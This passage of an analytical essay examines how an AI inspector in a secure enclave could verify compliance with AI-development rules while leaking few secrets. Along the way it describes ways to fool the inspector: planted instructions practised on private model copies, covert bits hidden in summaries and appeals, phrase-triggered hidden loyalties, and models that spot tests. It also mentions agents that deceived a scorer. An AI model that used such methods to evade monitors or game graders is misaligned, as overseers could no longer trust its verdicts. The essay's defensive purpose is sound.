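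Corrected records are riskier than second questions. The hashes exist to stop the developer from changing its records, so a correction should go into the enclave alongside the original and never replace it. A commenter on Rinberg's post objects that any data the parties submit themselves is too easy to tamper with, and suggests letting the enclave query the data centre directly.

Rinberg's public ledger is meant to guard against repeated appeals. If each appeal independently had a 5 per cent chance of fooling the inspector, a developer that appealed twenty times would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But nineteen failures followed by a success would look suspicious in the ledger.

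However, the ledger only discourages attempts that reach the enclave. Rinberg's prototype uses an open model, and he points out that anyone can practise on a private copy until they find an instruction that works. A guilty developer could do the same with its appeals and submit only the one that succeeded. Rinberg suggests approving several models and letting the enclave choose among them at random, so that a trick has to work on all of them to be reliable. Each party could also install its own detector for planted instructions, which the other party can't examine or practise against.

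The model's short summaries in the ledger, such as "Corrected a misspelled name", are free text that anyone can read. At 2.5 bits per token, a five-token summary carries about 12 bits, more than the 8 bits of the schema with clause, severity and confidence. If the software accepts any five tokens, a summary can carry up to 83 bits, enough to publish the weights of all twelve graders. Choosing from eight standard explanations instead would carry only 3 bits. The parties should also limit the number of appeals, because the inspector could send another bit each time it accepts or rejects an appeal.

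### The cost of opening reports after a "violation"

A natural compromise is to unseal the reasons only after a "violation" verdict. MIRI's overview highlights a similar idea in the work on verifying research restrictions, where automated reviews preserve privacy and involve humans only when necessary.

Suppose an inspector does 200 inspections a year and every developer is following the rule. The verdicts can carry at most $200 \times 2 = 400$ bits. If the inspector raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of inspections, false alarms open two reports in an average year, which adds 4,000 bits. Those two reports carry ten times as much as all the verdicts, but only a hundredth of what 200 reports would carry.

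That saving depends on the inspector's honesty, because the inspector decides both when a report opens and what it contains. A corrupt inspector could answer "violation" every time, which would open all 200 reports and release 400,000 bits. The developers would protest, but the agency would already have the reports.

A cap of $K$ opened reports a year limits the total to $400 + 2{,}000K$ bits. The cap should be high enough that an honest inspector rarely reaches it. With 200 inspections a year and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, more than six false alarms will occur in about one year out of 230, so six might be a sensible cap if real violations are rare. The total is then at most 12,400 bits. The agency would still receive every "violation" verdict, and only the extra explanations would wait. But even one report can easily hold the graders' weights, so a cap protects large secrets much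 better than small ones.

The parties could also require a second inspector to confirm a violation before the report opens. If both inspectors are honest and their mistakes are independent, they raise the same false alarm in one inspection out of 10,000, so a report opens by mistake about once in fifty years. If the second inspector copies the first in a tenth of cases, a report opens by mistake every four to five years.

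The second inspector helps most when the first is corrupt. The first may raise 200 alarms, but an honest second inspector confirms only about two of them, so the leak falls from 400,000 bits to about 4,000 on average. If both are corrupt, only the cap limits the leak.

| Arrangement | Reports opened a year | Bits in those reports |
|---|---|---|
| One honest inspector | 2 on average | 4,000 |
| One corrupt inspector | Up to 200 | 400,000 |
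| One corrupt inspector, cap of six | Up to 6 | 12,000 |
| Two honest inspectors | 0.02 on average | 40 |
| Corrupt first inspector, honest second | 2 on average | 4,000 |
| Two corrupt inspectors, cap of six | Up to 6 | 12,000 |

These figures use the working assumption of 2,000 bits per report. Confirmation also leaks a little information, because the agency learns whether each alarm led to an open report. An inspection now has five possible results instead of four, which raises the limit on the verdicts from 400 to 464 bits a year.

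Appeals should come before the report is unsealed. Rinberg argues that a good appeals process makes it reasonable to use a more sensitive inspector, which misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms. If reports were unsealed automatically, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would mean ten unsealed reports a year and 20,000 bits released. If appeals inside the enclave first cleared nine of the ten accused developers, only one report would be unsealed. The parties could still redact that report before the agency reads it.

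None of this works for an inspector that checks every job in a large data centre. At a million checks a day, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 opened reports a day. The parties would have to reserve sealed reports for occasional, thorough inspections.

### Why an accusation needs more reasons

England's Arbitration Act 1996 requires an arbitrator to give reasons for an award unless the parties agree to do without them. Parties who agree to this also give up the right to appeal to a court on a point of law. Rival states could likewise agree to accept unexplained verdicts, but they should expect to lose much of their ability to contest mistakes. London's maritime arbitrators have used something close to sealed reasons. They could outline their reasons in a separate, confidential document that the parties could not normally use to challenge the award.

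The House of Lords ruled on the use of secret evidence in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), a case about control orders, which restricted the lives of terrorism suspects. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates could see the secret evidence and argue for a suspect, but after seeing it they generally couldn't discuss the case with him. The court held that the suspect must learn enough about the allegations to give these lawyers effective instructions, even if the detail and the sources stayed secret. Lawyers call this minimum the "gist".

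In an AI inspection, the secrets belong to the accused developer, so it can read the full reasons without learning anyone else's secrets. It may, however, learn how the inspector works and use this to evade it next time. The agency can be given only a gist, such as the number of the clause and how long the breach lasted.

A "compliant" verdict gives the developer nothing to answer and the agency no sanction to justify. Explaining these verdicts would also release far more information in total. In the example with 200 inspections, opening the reports behind the 198 compliant verdicts would release 396,000 bits, compared with 4,000 for the two false alarms.

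However, a wrong clean verdict harms the agency, which usually has no way of knowing that it should appeal. The inspector should therefore write and seal its reasons for clean verdicts too. If an employee of the developer later reports a breach, the arbitrator can open the log to see whether the inspector overlooked the evidence or never received it. (MIRI's overview describes whistleblower protections as easy to introduce, since they need no new technology.) Cankaya also wants developers to keep the underlying records so that newer software can re-examine them. A developer hiding a breach would then have to guess what later inspectors might notice.

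## Why would anyone believe a verdict without reasons?

If the parties seal the inspector's reasons, the agency will receive most of the inspector's verdicts without explanation, so it will need another basis for believing them. Arms control researchers have worked on this problem since the 1990s, for inspections of nuclear weapons rather than training code.

### Green lights and red lights

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative to let the IAEA monitor plutonium that the two states had removed from their weapons programmes. Mayhew (2021) recounts in *Verification Is Possible* that experts quickly ruled out ordinary inspections because raw instrument readings could reveal secrets about the weapons.

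They designed an information barrier instead, which is equipment that measures a secret object and displays only a pass or a fail. The host places a closed container inside a shielded box, and the inspectors see a green light if the contents meet a requirement and a red light if they don't. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, list the requirements:

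| Question | What the equipment measures | Green light if |
|---|---|---|
| Is there plutonium? | Gamma rays | Plutonium is present |
| Is it weapons-grade? | Gamma rays | The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1 |
| Is there enough of it? | Neutrons and gamma rays | The mass exceeds an agreed threshold |

The inspectors learn that the ratio is below 0.1, but not what it is. Three lights carry at most 3 bits, about as much as a four-way verdict.

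*Information barriers and authentication* (MacArthur and Wolford, 2001) sets out two requirements for such a device. It must not release classified information, and the inspectors must have good reason to believe that the light reflects what is in the box. Engineers call meeting the second requirement the authentication problem. The two requirements are in tension because the raw data that would reassure the inspectors is what the host has to hide.

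The designers protected the secrets mainly by leaving out hardware that could retain them. The computers have no hard drives, the software is in read-only memory, and secret data stays in memory that empties when the power goes off. If anyone opens the equipment during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power.

To convince the inspectors, the designers gave the system two modes. In open mode, inspectors can measure unclassified plutonium and see all the data, while in secure mode they see only the lights. The measuring equipment receives no signal about which mode is on, so a dishonest host can't simply program it to give correct answers in open mode and false ones in secure mode.

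American laboratories built two prototypes. They demonstrated the second to a Russian delegation in 2000, measuring two unclassified samples in open mode and then a real weapon component in secure mode. The Russians chose one of the samples, and the operators measured it again in secure mode to show that the lights matched the earlier readings.

Secrecy also makes such a system harder to debug and test. The prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode, and in secure mode the engineers had no diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues suggest letting only the host read error codes. They also point out that inspectors can test the system only on unclassified materials, which may be very different from the weapons material it has to assess.

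The parties never settled who should supply the equipment. If the IAEA supplied it, the United States and Russia would examine it using secret methods and might reject it without explanation. The experts agreed that all three parties should design, build and test it together, but the initiative ended in 2002. American and Russian scientists kept testing a prototype until 2010. According to Mayhew, it satisfied Russian security officials, but the IAEA would still have to authenticate it. The prototype therefore came closer to meeting the host's demand than to meeting the inspectors'.

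### A joint device from Norway and Britain

Norway has no nuclear weapons, so when it joined the United Kingdom in a similar project in 2007, the two countries had to build their device without exchanging weapons secrets. The device shows only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. Hoibraten (2011) reports that each country built a prototype from a joint design, using commercially available parts.

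Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes the tests. In 2012 the team measured plutonium samples at Dounreay in Scotland, then improved the analysis and tested it in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples. They used the results to estimate how often the device would give a false pass or a false fail in a laboratory. They also wrote the software twice, once in a high-level language and once in assembly code, to find out which would be easier to authenticate. In 2015 they still called the device a research tool and were working out how to interpret its result for an object of unknown composition.

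Their exercises showed that inspectors also need to know about the device's surroundings. In 2010, Norwegians playing the inspectors visited a British site that stood in for a weapons facility. The hosts would not show them building plans or explain how the containers were made, so the inspectors could not rule out a host fooling the detector. Participants in the two countries' 2011 workshop discussed the related "initialization problem" of making sure an object entering the inspection is what the host claims. An AI inspection has the same problem, because attestation doesn't show that the developer supplied its real records.

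Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. They argue that verification has to produce high confidence even between states that hardly trust each other.

Trust has been hard to establish even for simple devices. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) concludes that almost thirty years of work had produced no widely accepted system, because it is hard to show that a device contains no hidden switches. The paper's prototype uses the 6502, an old processor with only about 4,200 transistors. Nobody expected the chip to measure warheads when it was designed, so nobody had a reason to sabotage it for that purpose. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston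 and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that avoids electronics altogether. It uses neutrons and special detectors to confirm that two objects are identical without revealing their shape or composition.

Comparing hashes does much the same for software, and it would be enough to enforce a rule that developers may deploy only approved models. But nobody has an approved copy of next quarter's training code to compare with. The parties also can't make a language model as easy to examine as a chip with 4,200 transistors, so they have to judge it mostly by how it performs.

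### Instruments that show only listed chemicals

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, has more practical experience. Its inspectors use an instrument that separates a sample into its components and measures each one's mass spectrum, a pattern that helps identify the chemical. Software then searches a database of known compounds for that pattern.

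A complete analysis of a sample could reveal a company's manufacturing secrets. *A data analysis routine to protect confidential information during GC-MS analysis* quotes a requirement from the body that prepared for the OPCW's work that instruments be able to record chemicals relevant to the inspection and suppress everything else. In "restricted" mode, inspectors can't use general libraries of chemicals. The OPCW laboratory acknowledges that this may prevent its chemists from fully identifying what a sample contains.

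The laboratory also describes two ways the result can be wrong. A false positive can have serious political consequences, and a chemical missing from the database may go unnoticed. An AI inspector with a fixed list of clauses may also miss problems that aren't on its list.

The OPCW's results have credibility partly because of the procedures around the instrument. Inspectors can split a sample into eight portions, leave one with the inspected state and set five aside. If they need outside analysis, at least two independent laboratories do it, and those laboratories take annual proficiency tests. The on-site database is also reviewed, and OPCW (2026) issued version 28, certified under a procedure that member states adopted in 2010.

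The restricted display on the inspectors' instrument is acceptable to both sides because it is one piece of evidence among several. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016) explains that inspectors may also tour the plant, inspect it, check the company's records and write a report. British officials check the inspectors' equipment against an approved list before it reaches the site.

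### A threshold is easier to test than a judgement

Plutonium is also easier to test for than compliance with a rule about AI. If a detector is right for ratios of 0.08 and 0.09, it will probably be right for 0.085. A language model may judge two versions of a function correctly and still misjudge a third because of a comment or an unusual variable name. A host can try to fool a radiation detector with shielding or another source, but physics limits the host's options, whereas a developer can write almost anything in its own code.

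*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes another difference. A chemical inspector checks whether a substance is present, but an AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. The invented case is easier because "Did any grader receive chain of thought?" is mostly a question of fact.

### Tests with known answers

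The parties can gather evidence about an inspector with known-answer tests, which use cases whose correct verdict the tester already knows. Some contain planted violations and others are clean. The software mixes them, unmarked, with real cases, for the same reason that the plutonium equipment received no signal about its mode. An inspector that could recognise tests might get all of them right and still be useless or corrupt in real cases.

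Suppose that the parties plant 300 violations and the inspector catches every one. If its true miss rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.99\%$$

Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick approximation. The limit rises to 1.6 per cent if the inspector misses one of the 300, and to 2.1 per cent if it misses two.

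The calculation assumes that the planted violations are a random sample of the violations the inspector will meet, but they never quite are. The agency would learn little about any other breach from three hundred versions of the same deleted line. If the parties spread 300 tests evenly over the sixteen clauses in the earlier schema, each clause gets about nineteen, and a perfect score on nineteen tests only puts the miss rate for that clause below about 15 per cent. Getting every clause below 1 per cent would take nearly 4,800 tests. Even then, the limit wouldn't apply to a violation that no tester had thought of.

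Clean cases may matter even more. In the earlier example, where 2 per cent of cases were violations, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate meant that only 27 per cent of "violation" verdicts were right. With the same 90 per cent detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.2 per cent for nine in ten of those verdicts to be right. Showing a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence takes almost 1,500 clean cases without a false alarm.

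Both parties should contribute tests, because they worry about different mistakes. The agency wants to know whether the inspector misses violations, and the developer wants to know whether it raises false alarms. They could do it as follows:

1. Each party writes test cases and seals the correct answers, publishing only a hash of them.
2. Simple code in the enclave shuffles the test cases with the real ones.
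3. The inspector judges every case in a separate session and remembers nothing from the others.
4. The parties unseal the answers, and the enclave releases only the number of mistakes of each kind.

Step 1 is hard for the agency because it has never seen the developer's code and can't easily imitate it. It could write small edits, such as one that disables a removal step, for the enclave to apply to copies of the real code. The developer would have to check that these edits don't extract secrets. For example, if an edit created a violation only when the coding grader's weight was above 0.3, the verdict would reveal whether it was. Releasing only totals would limit how much the verdicts could leak, because four-way verdicts on 300 tests could carry 600 bits, while a count of mistakes from 0 to 300 carries at most 8.2.

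Tests can't rule out a hidden loyalty either. If somebody has trained the model to answer falsely only when it sees a particular phrase, the tests will probably never include that phrase. The model might also guess which cases are tests because they look too tidy. The agents in the Hugging Face incident worked hard to deceive a scorer, so we shouldn't assume that a capable model ignores who might be grading it.

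A test record applies only to one model with one set of instructions, so replacing the model means repeating the tests. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect inspection protocols for AI to need continuous revision, because capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. The planted violations used in the tests would need revising too.

### When the developer tries to mislead the inspector

There are three main proposals for making it harder to mislead the inspector with planted instructions.

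One is Rinberg's random choice among several approved models. If a deception works on two models out of five, it succeeds in 40 per cent of inspections, and a developer that relies on it every quarter escapes detection for a year only 2.6 per cent of the time. When it fails, the sealed log contains the evidence. The choice has to come after the developer has committed to its records, and both sides should contribute to the random number so that neither can control it.

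This doesn't help if one deception works on all five models, which is plausible if they have similar training data. Using different models also makes inspections less consistent for honest developers. Rowstron's repeated inspections sometimes gave different answers even with the same model, and different models would probably disagree more. A developer with a borderline case might then receive "violation" because of an unlucky draw.

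Another is Rinberg's idea of a secret detector for each side. If each detector misses 20 per cent of attempts and their mistakes are independent, only 4 per cent of attempts get past both.

However, neither side can examine the other's detector, so either could abuse its own. The agency could use an alarm to signal a secret, and the developer could use one to stop an inspection that was going badly. An alarm should therefore lead only to "cannot determine", and the parties should agree on a limit to how many alarms either side may raise. Without these restrictions, the system would depend on a program that one side can't inspect, which the parties designed it to avoid.

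The remaining proposal is a majority vote among inspectors from different companies and countries. If five inspectors are each as accurate as the one in the earlier example and their errors are independent, a majority vote detects 99.1 per cent of violations and raises false alarms in 0.12 per cent of cases. The table shows how quickly the benefit shrinks if all five share one judgement in some cases.

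| Inspectors | Violations detected | False alarms | "Violation" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 5% | 27% |
| Five, with independent errors | 99.1% | 0.12% | 95% |
| Five, sharing one judgement in a tenth of cases | 98.2% | 0.60% | 77% |
| Five, sharing one judgement in half of cases | 94.6% | 2.6% | 43% |

Known-answer tests can show how often the models make the same mistakes, at least on the kinds of cases tested. A model's origin is a weaker guide, because companies in different countries may use much of the same public text and may even train their models on one another's outputs.

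A vote also makes covert signals harder to send. But a corrupt fifth model decides the verdict if the other four split evenly, and close votes are most likely in borderline cases, where a false answer would attract the least attention. The filter should release only the final verdict, because the exact split would carry extra information. Under Cankaya's stricter rule, the computers must all agree before anything is released, so one corrupt machine can't choose the verdict but can block every one.

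Using different hardware involves a similar trade-off. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that runs safety tests on a model inside an enclave and publishes one overall result. They note that the parties could repeat an audit on several makers' enclaves and each believe the result from the maker they trust. But every enclave holds the confidential data, so one broken enclave could leak it. If three makers' enclaves each independently have a 5 per cent chance of being insecure, the chance that all three are insecure is about 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is insecure is 14 per cent.

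None of these measures helps if the developer withholds the incriminating records, because five honest inspectors that read the same incomplete logs will reach the same wrong verdict.

### Do people trust the right verdicts?

Even a well-tested inspector is of limited use if officials believe its wrong verdicts as readily as its correct ones. Researchers who study how people use AI advice call the goal trust calibration, which means relying on a system more when it is likely to be right and less when it isn't.

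In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people predict, with a model's help, whether someone's income was above 50,000 dollars a year. Seeing the model's confidence in each prediction helped them match their trust to the model's reliability, but seeing how much each fact about the person had contributed to the prediction did not. Better-calibrated trust didn't make the final decisions more accurate. The researchers point out that correcting the model's mistakes also requires knowledge the model lacks. An official who can't see the code has very little such knowledge, so a low confidence score would mainly be a reason to ask for another inspection.

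Later work gives more reasons to be cautious about explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, and that longer explanations made people more confident even though the answers were no more accurate.

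An explanation can help when it makes checking easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which people solved mazes with a simulated AI system. Explanations reduced blind acceptance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. An explanation would make a verdict much easier to check for a second inspector with access to the code, but usually not for an agency official.

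Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, found that people's trust in a model was affected by both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. An agency rarely finds out whether a real verdict was right, so its officials would have to observe the inspector's accuracy mostly in known-answer tests.

The record has to be in a form that doesn't mislead them. If half of the test cases are violations, the inspector in the earlier example would be right in 95 per cent of its "violation" verdicts during testing. In real inspections, where violations are much rarer, it would be right in only 27 per cent. An official who saw only the first figure would trust the verdict far too much. The agency should therefore record the detection and false-alarm rates separately and use them to estimate how often a "violation"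 verdict would be right in real inspections.

Confidence scores need the same treatment. A band labelled "high confidence" means little until the parties count how often verdicts in that band are right. If all 60 test verdicts in the band are correct, the error rate on similar cases is probably below 5 per cent. These studies of trust all concern ordinary people doing short tasks. Officials who deal with the same inspector for years may learn to interpret its verdicts better, or may stop questioning them.

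### A person who comes back

Rinberg proposes combining a machine's short answers with a human evaluator's wide access. An evaluator from an independent organisation such as METR would get access to a developer's data and part of its code, and work out which questions are worth asking. The evaluator would turn each question into an automatic check in the enclave, which could then send out its one bit a week.

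The evaluator would return from time to time to confirm that the check is still connected to the developer's real systems and to look for new questions. Rinberg calls the answer to the agreed question a positive commitment. A negative commitment is an assurance that the forbidden activity isn't going on somewhere the check doesn't cover. The enclave can't provide that assurance by itself, but a person who has seen the whole operation may be able to.

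This arrangement deals with the weakness the Norwegian inspectors found in 2010, when they couldn't judge a measurement without understanding the building around it. An evaluator who notices a loophole the existing checks miss can also add a check for it.

The evaluator would also remember what he or she had seen, so the weekly bits would be only a small part of the information leaving the building. A developer may accept that from an independent organisation under a confidentiality agreement. Between rival states, however, the evaluator would be the kind of visitor the AI inspector was supposed to replace. A neutral inspectorate might be acceptable to both states, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that its findings are harder to dismiss as political. It would still have to protect its staff from bribery and recruitment.

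A developer that knows the evaluator comes on the first day of each quarter can disconnect the check on the second day and reconnect it in time for the next visit. Unannounced visits make this riskier. With a 1 in 13 chance of a visit in any week, a developer that disconnects the check for four weeks has a 27 per cent chance of being visited in that time. Records that the developer has already committed to by hash would let the evaluator look for earlier gaps as well.

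### The case for deep access and full findings

Some researchers think serious audits need much more than a few bits. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) criticise audits in which outsiders can only send a model inputs and look at its outputs. Nobody can test every possible input, so auditors may miss rare failures. A developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors also can't examine the model separately from the filters around it.

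"Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" calls for auditors to have white-box access, which lets them examine a model's weights and internal activity and train it further. It also calls for "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. An AI inspector that reads training code and logs already has much of this outside-the-box access, so a short verdict doesn't have to rest on a shallow inspection. The paper also describes an intermediate form of access, in which auditors can run any process on a model but can't copy its weights. An enclave could provide something similar.

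They would object to a bare verdict because, they conclude, nobody can properly interpret an audit's results without knowing the auditors' access and methods. Without giving away the developer's secrets, the parties can disclose much of this, including the question, the inspector's instructions, the kinds of record it read and its results on known-answer tests. "Compliant" means much more to a reader who knows that the inspector read every grader's code and caught all 300 planted violations.

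The verdict still omits the findings. Casper and colleagues value audits partly because auditors can trace a problem to the decision that caused it and help the developer fix it. They also point to laws that entitle people to an explanation when an automated decision harms them. A verdict with a clause number does little to help fix a problem or explain a harmful decision, although the developer can learn more by opening the sealed reasons.

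Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international organisation that would monitor computing continuously and send people to a site when something looked wrong. They want some anomalies to trigger an inspection automatically, because states are reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally. The chemical weapons treaty lets any member demand a challenge inspection of another, but the UK government's guide records that no state had ever done so. An AI inspector's verdict of "violation" could trigger an inspection in the same automatic way. The organisation would then need only enough confidence in the verdict to justify a visit, which is much less than a sanction would require.
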